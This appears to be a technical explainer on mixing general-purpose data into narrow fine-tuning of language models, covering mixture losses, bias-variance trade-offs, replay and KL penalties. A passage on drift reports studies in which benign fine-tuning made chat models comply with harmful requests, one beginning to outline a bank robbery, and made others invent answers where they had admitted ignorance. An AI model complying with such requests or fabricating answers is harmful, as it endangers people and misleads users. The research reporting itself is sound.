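# Mixing general-purpose data into narrow fine-tuning of language models to limit drift

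## What drifts in narrow fine-tuning, and what mixing does

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it good at one task, such as answering medical questions or writing in a firm's house style. The examples of that task are the *target data*. Training on them changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that produce all of its behaviour, so the model also changes in areas the target data do not cover. *Drift* is this unwanted change, measured against the model before fine-tuning. One of the oldest remedies is to mix in *general data*, meaning ordinary pretraining text or broad instruction examples, so that each update trains the old abilities along with the new one.

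### How a model reaches fine-tuning, and why it drifts

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Pretraining runs this exercise over a huge body of web text, code and books, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, write for a sequence of $T$ tokens as

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

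The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the token that comes next. After pretraining, the model does little except continue text. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good answers, using the same kind of loss, computed on the answer given the request. Next, alignment uses human preferences to favour some answers over others, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and better ones receive higher scores as a reward. Much of a chat model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, or to reply that it does not know, comes from alignment.

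*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) documents a real, multi-stage training pipeline in full. Its largest model saw 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 1.9 trillion more in "mid-training", which has the same objective but uses more carefully chosen text. The model then went through reinforcement learning in five separate domains and, last, supervised fine-tuning. Someone adapting such a model to a narrow task has far less data. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) used target sets of 300,000 to 30 million tokens to imitate realistic cases. The largest of these is about one five-hundred-thousandth the size of the K2 model's pretraining text.

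A network with billions of weights can fit a few thousand target examples in many ways, which can differ in how they affect its French grammar or its response to a request for help with a robbery. The target loss depends only on the model's predictions on the target examples, so it doesn't favor solutions that preserve these other behaviors. A network also spreads each piece of knowledge over many weights and uses each weight for many purposes, so an update for one task usually disturbs others.

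Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, bound how much a single training step can raise the loss on old tasks. Under some smoothness assumptions, the increase is at most a constant times the learning rate times the square root of the current batch's loss, plus a smaller second-order term. The bound is therefore largest early in training, when loss on the target examples is still high. The actual increase depends on the direction of the step and may be smaller than the bound.

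*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy experiment in which a transformer with two million parameters learned four tasks on three-digit numbers in turn: addition, reversal, sorting and addition modulo 1000. Training on each new task wiped out the model's accuracy on the earlier ones, even though it had room for both sorting and addition, and learning to sort does not require forgetting how to add. The forgetting disappeared when examples of the earlier tasks were added to the training data.

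### Three kinds of drift

The simplest kind of drift is a higher loss on general text. Bethune and colleagues use the rise in pretraining loss to measure *forgetting*, the part of drift that is lost knowledge or skill. The rise takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly, but its units mean little to most people, so Marek and colleagues convert it into lost pretraining. A score of 90% means that the fine-tuned model predicts general text as well as if it had been pretrained on 10% fewer tokens. Neither measure shows which abilities got worse.

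One has to test a model's skills to see which ones narrow fine-tuning has damaged. Prashant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions about them rose from 53.5% to 83.5%, but it lost 19.6 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 9.4 points on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions. Llama-3-8B, trained on the same data, lost only 3.6 points on MMLU but 21.7 on IFEval. Averaged over four benchmarks, the two models fell by almost the same amount (9.6 and 9.0 points), so the average would have hidden that Qwen3-4B mostly lost knowledge while Llama-3-8B mostly lost the ability to follow instructions.

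A benchmark score can hide forgetting, since a model that loses ten correct answers and gains ten others scores the same as before. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore counts forgetting item by item, as questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior, even though its knowledge may be intact. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, briefly fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data and then sent them harmful requests. In 84 of the 138 fine-tuned models, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused to explain how to rob a bank. It began to lay out a plan after 200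 steps on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, but still refused when given the same amount of training on school mathematics problems instead.

The same group trained a linear classifier on each original model's internal states to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classifier worked as well as before in all 138 fine-tuned models. The models still distinguished the two kinds of request but no longer acted on the difference.

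Honesty seems to go the same way. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, found that a model fine-tuned on factual questions made up answers where it had previously admitted ignorance, although its internal states still separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones. About 60 training steps on honesty examples brought much of the old behaviour back, which is hard to square with the idea that the training had erased it. (Emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training data produce broadly harmful behaviour, is a more extreme change of conduct, and the section on KL penalties takes it up.)

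General data probably protects little beyond the behaviour it exercises. A model's loss on web text could stay flat while the model refuses less often, since ordinary web text contains few occasions to refuse. Broad instruction data can also weaken refusals. Alpaca, the sort of dataset that people use as general data, did so in all 21 of the low-rank fine-tunes that Cao and colleagues ran with it on their seven standard (non-mixture-of-experts) models.

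### The mixture loss

To mix, choose a *mixing fraction* $p$ between 0 and 1. For each training example, draw from the general data with probability $p$ and from the target data otherwise. Bethune and colleagues show in two lines what this does to the objective:

$$P_{\text{mix}}(x) = (1-p)\,P_{\text{target}}(x) + p\,P_{\text{general}}(x)$$

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{mix}}\,\ell(x,\theta) = (1-p)\,L_{\text{target}} + p\,L_{\text{general}}$$

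Here $\ell(x,\theta)$ is the loss on one example $x$ under weights $\theta$, and the second line holds because the average over a mixture is the mixture of the averages. Dividing by $1-p$ does not move the minimum, and leaves

$$L_{\text{target}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{general}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This is the target loss plus a penalty on general loss, with *penalty weight* $\lambda$. An even mix corresponds to $\lambda = 1$, and a mix with 10% general data to $\lambda \approx 0.11$. Marek and colleagues start from the penalty form and in some experiments use $\lambda = 10$, which corresponds to ten general examples for every target example.

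The equivalence holds on average and depends on how the code averages the loss. Suppose one example in ten is a general passage of 1,000 tokens and the other nine are target answers of 100 tokens each. If the loss is a mean over all tokens in the batch, the general passage supplies 1,000 of the 1,900 tokens, so general data gets 53% of the weight in the loss despite being 10% of the examples. Bethune and colleagues avoid this problem by cutting everything into sequences of 1,024 tokens.

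Now follow one batch. Take 112 such sequences, the batch size at which they pretrained their largest model (1.27 billion parameters), with the Enron company's emails as target data, web text as general data, and $p$ = 5%. The expected number of web sequences is 5.6; say that this batch has 6, along with 106 sequences of email. The model predicts every next token in all 112, and the training code computes for each sequence a gradient, the direction in which the weights should move to lower that sequence's loss fastest. The update follows the average:

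$$g = \frac{106\,g_{\text{email}} + 6\,g_{\text{web}}}{112}$$

At the first step, $g_{\text{web}}$ contributes little beyond noise, because pretraining has already lowered the model's loss on web text and, on average, no small change to the weights lowers it much further. As training on emails moves the weights, web loss rises and the average web gradient starts to pull them back. It doesn't resist changes that help with emails without harming performance on web text. This assumes that the general data resemble the pretraining data. If the text is unfamiliar, the pull begins at the first step and moves the model towards fitting the new text instead of back to its original state.

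In these experiments, setting $p$ to 1% was enough to prevent most forgetting. At that setting, the same batch would hold about one web sequence on average, and roughly a third of batches would hold none ($0.99^{112} \approx 0.32$). Those batches train the model on email alone, and later batches have to correct any resulting drift. Marek and colleagues mostly remove this randomness by pairing each batch of target data with a separate batch of general data.

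### What the other constraints hold still

Weight decay and low-rank updates are two of the three main alternatives to mixing. *Weight decay*, in its usual form, shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, so it restrains the size of the weights rather than keeping them near their pretrained values. A *low-rank update* (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains only a small low-rank matrix added to them. This limits the possible updates but doesn't constrain the model's behaviour within that limit. In Cao and colleagues' paper, 66 of the 84 fine-tunes with weakened refusals used LoRA.

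A *KL penalty* is a loss term that grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away, during fine-tuning, from those of the *reference model*, a frozen copy made before fine-tuning. It is named after KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

A KL penalty toward the reference model is similar to mixing, but the two can favor different probabilities. Suppose a general passage continues with "Paris", and the reference model gave that word a probability of 0.6 while the fine-tuned model gives it 0.8. This increase lowers the training loss on the passage when it is mixed in, but raises the KL penalty because the fine-tuned model has moved away from the reference.

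### From rehearsal to replay

The problem is older than language models. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network the addition facts involving one, then those involving two. After one round of training on the twos, it could no longer answer the ones properly. They found that the interference was catastrophic when the network learned the material in sequence but not when it learned everything together, which is most of the argument for mixing.

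*Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ding and Wang, 2025) traces the remedy to Robins, who in 1995 proposed rehearsal, which means retraining on some of the old material while learning the new. For cases where the old material was no longer available, he suggested "pseudo-rehearsal" on artificial substitutes. In later work on *experience replay*, researchers stored a sample of past examples and trained on them together with the new ones. The term *replay* now covers all of these methods, whether they use the original examples or substitutes.

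Mixing came into use in training chat assistants with OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations by human labellers, trained a second model to predict which answers labellers preferred, and used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. Although the training already included a KL penalty, the model became worse than GPT-3 on several public language benchmarks, a decline they discuss as an "alignment tax". They then added gradients from pretraining text to the reinforcement-learning updates. This removed most of the loss, hardly changed the labellers' preferences, and worked better than a stronger KL penalty. The model trained with mixing still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading-comprehension tests.

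OpenAI had its own pretraining data, but most people who fine-tune a model today don't have the original data, because developers seldom publish their pretraining or instruction sets (*K2-Horizon* is an exception). They can instead use the model itself to generate substitute data, which makes pseudo-rehearsal much easier than it was in 1995. Marek and colleagues prompted an instruction-tuned Llama model with only the beginning-of-text token, and it produced passable pretraining documents, including the abstract of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella, and some Python code.

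Mixing is more common at some stages of training than at others. In adaptation to new domains, replay is the most widely adopted defence against forgetting, according to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026). *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) reports that practitioners rarely use replay in supervised fine-tuning to improve the target task, because they do not expect it to help. In that paper's controlled experiments, however, adding the right share of general text let a small model get as much out of its target data as ordinary fine-tuning would have got from up to 1.87 times as much.

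## Bias and variance: why off-task data can help or hurt

Kotha and Liang found that general data can improve a model at the target task, even though it comes from a different distribution. When the target set is small, another sample of the same size would have produced a somewhat different model. *Variance* measures how much the model would differ from sample to sample. General data reduces variance because there is so much of it, but it also pulls the model towards the wrong distribution, and this systematic error is *bias*. Mixing helps on the target task when it reduces variance by more than it increases squared bias.

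### The trade-off for a single mean

Take a "model" that consists of one number, an estimate of the mean of the target distribution. There are $n$ target points with variance $s^2$, and $m$ general points with the same variance but a mean that is off by $d$. The estimate puts weight $w$ on the general average:

$$\hat\mu = (1-w)\,\bar{x}_{\text{target}} + w\,\bar{x}_{\text{general}}$$

Minimising the mixture loss of the previous section gives exactly this estimate when the loss is squared error, with $w$ equal to the mixing fraction $p$. Its bias is $wd$. The two samples are independent, so their variances add, and the expected squared error is

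$$E(w) = (1-w)^2\,\frac{s^2}{n} + w^2\left(d^2 + \frac{s^2}{m}\right).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight and the error at that weight:

$$w^* = \frac{s^2/n}{s^2/n + d^2 + s^2/m}, \qquad E(w^*) = (1-w^*)\,\frac{s^2}{n}.$$

The error with target data alone is $s^2/n$, so the best weight is also the share of that error which the general data remove.

Let $s^2 = 1$ and $d = 0.2$, and let $m$ be so large that $s^2/m$ is negligible. With 10 target points, $w^* = 0.1/0.14 \approx 0.71$, and the error falls from 0.1 to 0.029. With 1,000 target points, $w^* = 0.001/0.041 \approx 0.02$, and the error falls by only about 2%, from 0.001 to 0.00098. The same general data help less in the second case because there is less variance to remove.

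Any weight below $2w^*$ gives a lower error than target data alone. With 10 target points, every possible weight is below this limit, and even the general average alone has an error of only 0.04. With 1,000 points, the limit is about 0.05, and keeping the weight of 0.71 from the smaller problem would give an error of 0.02, twenty times the error with no general data. A mixing fraction that worked for a tiny target set is therefore a poor guide for a large one.

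The formula also shows what one trades by selecting a subset of the general data. Selection can lower $d$, but it lowers $m$ too, and only the sum $d^2 + s^2/m$ matters. With 10 target points and $s^2 = 1$:

| General points kept | Offset $d$ | $d^2 + s^2/m$ | Best $w$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (all) | 0.2 | 0.041 | 0.71 | 0.029 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.83 | 0.017 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.66 | 0.034 |

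Keeping the 100 closest points nearly halves the error, but keeping only 20 gives a larger error than using the full pool. Even a perfect subset, with $d = 0$, needs about 25 points to match the full pool. This limit hardly matters for web text, because 1% of a billion documents is still ten million, but it matters more for an instruction set of a few thousand examples.

The table applies only if selection brings the general mean closer to the true target mean. In practice, we see only the target sample. If we keep the general points closest to the sample mean, the subset shares the sample's noise, so adding it can no longer average that noise out.

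### Choosing the weight when the offset is unknown

*Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2024) studies the same problem for models with many parameters. Surrogate data come from a cheaper source and correspond to general data here. For a mean in several dimensions, the formula above holds with the variance terms multiplied by the number of dimensions and $d^2$ replaced by the squared distance between the two means. At the best weight, the mixture has a lower expected error than target data alone, however distant the surrogate data are.

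This follows from the shape of $E(w)$. Near $w = 0$, the variance falls in proportion to $w$, while the squared bias grows only with $w^2$, so a small step towards almost any fixed point reduces the error. Statisticians know this as Stein's paradox. The best weight depends on the unknown offset, but Stein's work implies that one can estimate a good enough weight from the data if the mean has at least three dimensions. For other models, Jain and colleagues try a range of weights and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out target data.

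They tested this on several pairs of datasets. In one, a classifier learned to tell positive from negative IMDB film reviews, with Rotten Tomatoes reviews as the surrogate data. Weighting the two sources well gave a lower test error than using either alone. Pooling the examples, which weights each dataset by its size, could raise the error as surrogate data accumulated. In a simulated regression, surrogate data helped even when their true coefficients were at right angles to those of the target. The simulation used a very small, fixed penalty on coefficient size, so a better-tuned penalty might have given some of the same gain without surrogate data.

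The same paper fits the results with a scaling law. Let $T_n$ be the excess error of a model trained on $n$ target examples, $G_m$ that of a model trained on $m$ surrogate examples, and $G_\infty$ its limit as $m$ grows, all measured on the target task. Then

$$E(w) \approx w^2 G_\infty + \left[w^2\,(G_m - G_\infty)^{1/\beta} + (1-w)^2\,T_n^{1/\beta}\right]^{\beta},$$

where the exponent $\beta$ describes how fast error falls with more data. With $\beta = 1$ this is the formula for the mean. Its practical use is that one can train a few models on each source separately and predict the best mixture from them. This requires that a model trained only on the second source can attempt the target task, which is plausible for two kinds of film review and less so for web text and a company's tool-calling format.

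### A bound under which the best weight can be zero

An older theory leads to a less generous conclusion. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier that minimises a weighted sum of its errors on a small target set and on a large set from another source. They prove an upper bound on its target error. In the notation used here, and without constants and logarithms, the part that depends on the weight is

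$$2\sqrt{V\left(\frac{(1-w)^2}{n} + \frac{w^2}{m}\right)} + 2wA.$$

$V$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. $A$ combines two kinds of mismatch. The first is the distance between the two sets of inputs, which one can estimate by training a classifier to tell them apart. The second is the combined error of the best single classifier over both sources. If no classifier can do well on both, $A$ is large even when the inputs look alike.

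The expression under the root is the variance from the previous calculation. The bias term, however, grows in proportion to $w$ instead of $w^2$, so the bias from a small $w$ is no longer negligible compared with the reduction in variance. Once $n$ exceeds $V/A^2$, the bound is lowest at $w = 0$, which means ignoring the other data even if the supply is infinite. For a linear classifier on 1,600 word features ($V$ = 1,601) and $A$ = 0.715, this threshold is about 3,130 target examples.

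But the weight that minimises an upper bound on the error need not minimise the error itself. Jain and colleagues object that bounds of this kind do not show the full advantage of weighted training. The disagreement is small in practice, since the "free" gain was about 2% in the example of the mean with 1,000 target points.

Ben-David and colleagues compared the bound with real errors on Amazon product reviews, using clothing as the target and other products, such as books and kitchenware, as the second source. The bound's numerical values were useless, as they expected with so little data, but its shape was informative. Test error first fell and then rose as the weight moved from one source to the other. More distant products gave higher errors. Adding labelled clothing reviews moved the best weight towards the target, and with enough of them it was best to use only clothing reviews.

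### A regression model of fine-tuning

Neither theory starts from a pretrained model, but Kotha and Liang's toy model does. They built it to explain why replay might help on the target task. It is a linear regression with 400 coefficients. They draw a pretraining vector of coefficients at random, then add independent noise of variance 0.1 to each coefficient to get the vector for the target task. Each observation has noise of variance 1. Pretraining uses enough points to recover the first vector almost exactly. Fine-tuning then fits $n$ target points by least squares. With fewer than 400 points, many vectors fit perfectly, and fine-tuning returns the one closest to the pretrained vector.

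This procedure already stays as near as it can to where it started, yet it overfits badly. For this set-up, the expected squared distance from the true target vector is

$$40\left(1 - \frac{n}{400}\right) + \frac{n}{399-n}.$$

The first term is the part of the shift that the model has not yet learned from the target points, and the second is noise that it has fitted as if it were signal. The error is about 13 with 300 target points but about 44 with 390, which is worse than the 40 from not fine-tuning at all. As the number of points approaches the number of coefficients, the model needs increasingly extreme coefficients to fit every noisy observation exactly.

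In their simulations, mixing pretraining points into the fit (replay) greatly reduced this overfitting, and it beat plain fine-tuning when target points were neither very few nor very many. Ridge regularisation, which penalises squared coefficients, did much better still. Because fine-tuning here learns only the difference from the pretrained vector, the penalty pulls the model back to that vector. According to large-sample formulas, with 390 target points, adding 390 replayed points cuts the expected error from 44 to about 22, while the best ridge penalty cuts it to about 6.

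The comparison is a little unfair to general data. Kotha and Liang tuned the number of replayed points but gave each one full weight, so each brought its own noise and pulled on some directions more than others. Suppose instead that there are $m$ replayed points, each with the small weight $\lambda/m$. As $m$ grows, their average loss settles down to a constant plus $\lambda$ times the squared distance from the pretrained vector, which is precisely the ridge penalty. The lesson for mixing is to prefer many different general examples at a low weight to a few at a high one. Drawing fresh general text at every step, while the target set repeats, comes close to that. (In their language models, ordinary weight decay did not deliver what ridge delivers here, a result that belongs with the comparison of penalties below.)

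Dataset weights have no effect if the model fits every example exactly. *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2024) analyses linear models with more parameters than data points, which fit two pooled datasets perfectly using the smallest coefficients that do so. Multiplying the loss on one dataset by ten changes nothing, because that loss is already zero. General data can do real harm in this setting, and lowering its weight does not help. In certain cases where the two datasets have different true coefficients, adding the second always hurts if the signal is weak relative to the noise. With a stronger signal, it helps if the difference between the coefficients is below a threshold.

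A language model may well memorise a small target set, but it cannot fit fresh web text exactly, so the fraction of web text in the mix continues to affect training. If the general data is instead a few hundred examples repeated for many epochs, their gradients shrink as the model memorises them, and they affect training less and less.

### When replay increases forgetting

General data are usually mixed in to prevent forgetting rather than to help on the target task, and the basic case for this use is strong. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a model that mixes an "old" and a "new" component and learns by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. With only new data, the loss is lowest when the old component has zero weight, even though the model could represent it perfectly. Adding old samples to the training data moves this optimum, but mixing the old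 component into the model's side of the objective while still training only on new data leaves it unchanged.

That result concerns unlimited data. With a few replayed examples, forgetting can get worse. *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) shows this for noiseless linear regression where one set of coefficients solves all the tasks. Its basic example has three inputs. The first task contains $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the second contains $x_3$. Inputs $x_1$ and $x_3$ are at right angles, so learning one does not affect the other, but $x_2$ overlaps with both.

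For example, let $x_1 = (1,0,0)$, $x_2 = (1,1,1)/\sqrt{3}$ and $x_3 = (0,1,0)$, and suppose that after the first task the coefficients differ from the true ones by $(0,1,-1)$. This difference causes no error on $x_1$ or $x_2$. Training on $x_3$ alone removes the middle component and leaves $(0,0,-1)$, which gives a squared error of 0.33 on $x_2$ and none on $x_1$. If the learner also replays $x_2$, the nearest solution leaves a difference of $(0.5, 0, -0.5)$, which gives no error on $x_2$ but a squared error of 0.25 on $x_1$. Replay therefore lowers the total squared error on the old task from 0.33 to 0.25 if the task has one example of each kind, but raises it from 0.33 to 2.5 if the task has ten examples like $x_1$ and one like $x_2$.

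Mahdaviyeh and colleagues extend this to long sequences of tasks, where replaying one badly chosen example makes forgetting persist when it would otherwise fade as the number of tasks grows. For some pairs of tasks in high dimensions, replaying randomly chosen examples also increases forgetting on average, even when the number of examples is a sizeable fraction of the dimension. This harm arises in pairs of tasks that are close but not identical.

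They also show that replay cannot hurt if there would have been no forgetting without it. For two tasks, they show that it cannot hurt on average over possible true solutions if the directions each task leaves undetermined are at least 45 degrees apart.

The effect also appears in small neural networks. In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and then 6s from 7s, and replay helped regardless of how many examples were replayed. When the first task was 0 against 6 and the second 1 against 7, replaying two old images increased forgetting, and replay helped only with four or more. These numbers are tiny compared with the thousands of general sequences in a typical fine-tuning run, so this is weak evidence against mixing in practice. It is a better argument against replaying a very narrow selection, which can protect the selected examples while making the network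 forget similar ones.

*Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) proves that, in its model of learning, a learner can forget an early task even when it replays all the earlier data, if the accumulated noise of later tasks outweighs the early task's signal. Learning tasks with stronger signals first can help prevent this.

### Estimating drift from a sample

Measuring drift is a separate estimation problem with its own bias and variance. The aim is to choose a subset of examples to test and use it to estimate the average drift, such as the average rise in loss, over a large pool of general examples. A subset that is good for training may be unsuitable for this estimate.

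Suppose the pool has 1,000 examples. Ten of them drift by 5 and the other 990 by 0.1, so the true average is 0.149. The average of a random sample of 50 is an unbiased estimate, since its mean over all possible samples is 0.149. But about 60% of samples miss all ten high-drift examples and give an average of 0.1. Samples that include one give about 0.2, and those that include two give about 0.3. The standard deviation of the estimate is 0.067, almost half the true average.

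Suppose we rank the examples by drift with a perfect selection score and test the top 50. They include all ten bad examples, and their average drift is 1.08, about seven times the true mean. This sample is excellent for finding out what broke, but it gives a badly biased estimate of average drift. Testing more examples reduces the bias only by adding examples with less drift.

*Importance weighting* combines the two approaches. One draws example $i$ with a known probability $q_i$, which can be higher for suspicious examples, and divides its drift $D_i$ by that probability. With $M$ draws from a pool of $N$, allowing repeats, the estimate is

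$$\hat{D} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{D_{i_j}}{N q_{i_j}}.$$

An example that is ten times as likely to enter the sample counts for a tenth as much, so the estimate is right on average however good or bad the score is. Its variance does depend on the quality of the score. If half of the draws go to the ten bad examples and half to the rest, the standard deviation for 50 draws is about 0.007, a tenth of what random sampling gives. If a poor score instead puts 90% of the draws on 500 harmless examples, and the ten bad ones are in the half that gets the other 10%, the standard deviation rises to about 0.16, more than the true mean. Most samples then contain no bad example, and in the occasional sample that does, the bad example counts for five times its normal weight.

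Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, work out this method for active learning, where a learner chooses which examples to label. They give corrected weights for sampling without repeats, where the simple formula above is biased. They also prove that sampling in proportion to the loss itself gives the exact average from any number of draws. Nobody can do this in practice, since it requires knowing the losses in advance, but the result shows what a good score should approximate.

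Weights can remove the bias only if every example has some chance of selection. A fixed top-50 list gives all other examples no chance, so weights cannot correct its bias. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the draws uniformly at random and the rest by score. In the formula above, this also caps every weight at $1/\varepsilon$. If half of the draws are uniform, no weight exceeds 2, which limits the damage a poor score can do.

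### Why unbiased weights can be wrong for training

The evidence is against applying the same correction as a rule when a selection score picks general data for training. When Farquhar and colleagues trained models on actively chosen examples, the corrective weights improved linear regression but slightly worsened neural networks that classified images, even where the weighted estimate of the loss had lower variance. They attribute this to two errors that had been cancelling out. Overfitting makes the loss on the training data too low an estimate of the true loss, while selecting hard examples pushes the estimate up. The weights removed only the second error, so it no longer offset the first.

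Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023), in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, reach a similar conclusion with a different approach. They compare ways of choosing part of a dataset for training, and prove that schemes with unbiased weights can be worse than biased ones by an arbitrarily large factor. In linear regression, for example, points far from the centre of the data determine the slope more precisely than points near the centre, so choosing more of the far points helps. Giving those points less weight to remove the bias loses much of that benefit.

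In an image-classification test with 34,345 examples, a well-chosen subset with as little as 40% of the data matched the full dataset's error, and some subsets had lower error. The best selection scheme depended on the fraction kept, so a single ranking of the examples does not suit every subset size. Hard examples were usually more useful, but taking only the hardest sometimes failed badly, and in some high-dimensional problems easy examples were better. These results concern selection from a single distribution for one task. Someone selecting general data also wants to preserve abilities that the selection score may not detect, which is a further reason to include some random examples.

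## Where the general data comes from

General data can come from four sources: the model's original training data, a public substitute, the reference model's own answers to general prompts, and text that the reference model generates without a prompt. The choice depends first on what the developer has published.

| Source | What it requires | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Original training data | A developer who released it | Rarely available; licence terms |
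| Public substitute | An open corpus or instruction set of a similar kind | Style and content unlike what the model learned |
| Reference model's answers to general prompts | The model and a broad set of prompts | Repeats the model's errors; covers only what the prompts ask about |
| Unprompted text from the reference model | The model's weights | Uneven topics, repetitive text, leaked training data |

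### Real and self-generated text compared

Marek and colleagues pretrained their own 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a filtered web corpus, so they could compare real pretraining text with a replacement. They then fine-tuned the model on 10 million tokens of mathematical text for several passes, stopping when the loss on held-out text began to rise. For general data, they used either FineWeb-Edu or text sampled from the pretrained model, with a penalty weight of 10.

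Plain fine-tuning learned the mathematics well but forgot much of the general text. Replay prevented most of this, and self-generated text worked as well as the real thing. A KL penalty on the replayed text gave the least forgetting, with ordinary next-token training only slightly behind. (LoRA without replay learned less than plain fine-tuning and also forgot more, a result for the section on low-rank updates.)

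Most people don't have the pretraining data of the model they are fine-tuning. Meta has not published this data for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, so Marek and colleagues tried two replacements. One was text from the open corpus used to train another model, OLMo 3, and the other was text that Llama generated when given only its start token. They fine-tuned Llama on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge.

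Fine-tuning on Verilog alone lowered these scores. A KL penalty computed on either OLMo text or self-generated text prevented almost all of this decline. Next-token training on the same OLMo text caused more forgetting than fine-tuning on Verilog alone.

### Why the loss matters on borrowed text

Marek and colleagues suggest that next-token training on OLMo text forced Llama to learn a second new distribution on top of Verilog, while the KL penalty only held its predictions in place. The algebra fits this explanation. Take one context, and let $\pi(v)$ be the reference model's probability for the next token $v$, $p(v)$ the probability from the model in training, and $q(v)$ the frequency with which $v$ actually comes next in the general text. The average next-token loss is

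$$-\sum_v q(v)\log p(v) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $H(q)$, the entropy of the text, does not depend on the model. This loss is lowest when $p = q$, so it pulls the model towards the text. The KL penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$, is lowest when $p = \pi$. It uses the general text only as a supply of contexts and ignores which token really came next.

The gradients show the same difference. A model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If the actual next token is $y$, the derivatives with respect to the logit of $v$ are

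$$\text{next-token loss: } p(v) - \mathbf{1}[v=y], \qquad \text{KL penalty: } p(v) - \pi(v).$$

Suppose the reference model gives some token a probability of 0.6. At the first step of fine-tuning $p = \pi$, so the KL gradient is exactly zero. The next-token gradient is −0.4 when the token does come next and 0.6 when it does not. If the token comes next in only 30% of such contexts in the substitute text, the average gradient is

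$$0.3 \times (-0.4) + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.3,$$

which steadily lowers the token's probability. Larger batches do not help, because this is a bias.

On self-generated text the token comes next 60% of the time, and the average is $0.6 \times (-0.4) + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0$. The two losses therefore agree in expectation. Bansal and Sanghavi (2025), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, derive the same result for whole texts. For texts $x$ sampled from the reference model,

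$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[\log \pi(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[\log p(x)].$$

The first term is a constant, and the second, including its minus sign, is the ordinary next-token loss on the sampled text. Sampling from the reference model beforehand and adding the samples to the mix therefore applies a KL penalty without running the reference model during training. This holds only for sampling at temperature 1, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lowering the temperature or keeping only the best samples changes $q$, so training again pulls the model away from the reference model.

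The next-token loss is still noisier because it treats one sampled token as the right answer at each position, while a KL penalty compares the whole vocabulary. In the example, the next-token gradient averages zero, but each value is −0.4 or 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.49. The KL gradient is zero every time. Marek and colleagues attribute the difference between the two losses on self-generated text to this noise, together with small batches. By default, their replay batch was a quarter the size of the target batch, and a penalty weight of 10 multiplies the whole gradient, including its noise, by ten.

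*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that sampling noise alone can make a model worse. The company fine-tuned Qwen3-32B only on the model's own answers, sampled at temperature 1. On average this should change nothing, yet the model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell at every practical learning rate. According to the post, each finite batch differs a little from the model's true distribution, so each update moves the model slightly, and these movements add up. Replay with the next-token loss can therefore cause some drift of its own, even with ideal data.

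### How harmful is a substitute in practice?

The Verilog result comes from one experiment on one small chat model, and other work finds substitutes useful. In *Mix-CPT*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two base models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, on Wikipedia, mathematics or code. In all six cases, mixing in public instruction and preference data with the next-token loss gave a higher average score over several domains than training on the domain text alone. Llama trained on mathematics averaged 43.6 without the public data and 45.9 with it, which was also its score before any training. Adding a loss term that kept predictions close to the original model's raised the average to 48.0. This term also helped in the other five cases, by 0.2 to 1.6 points.

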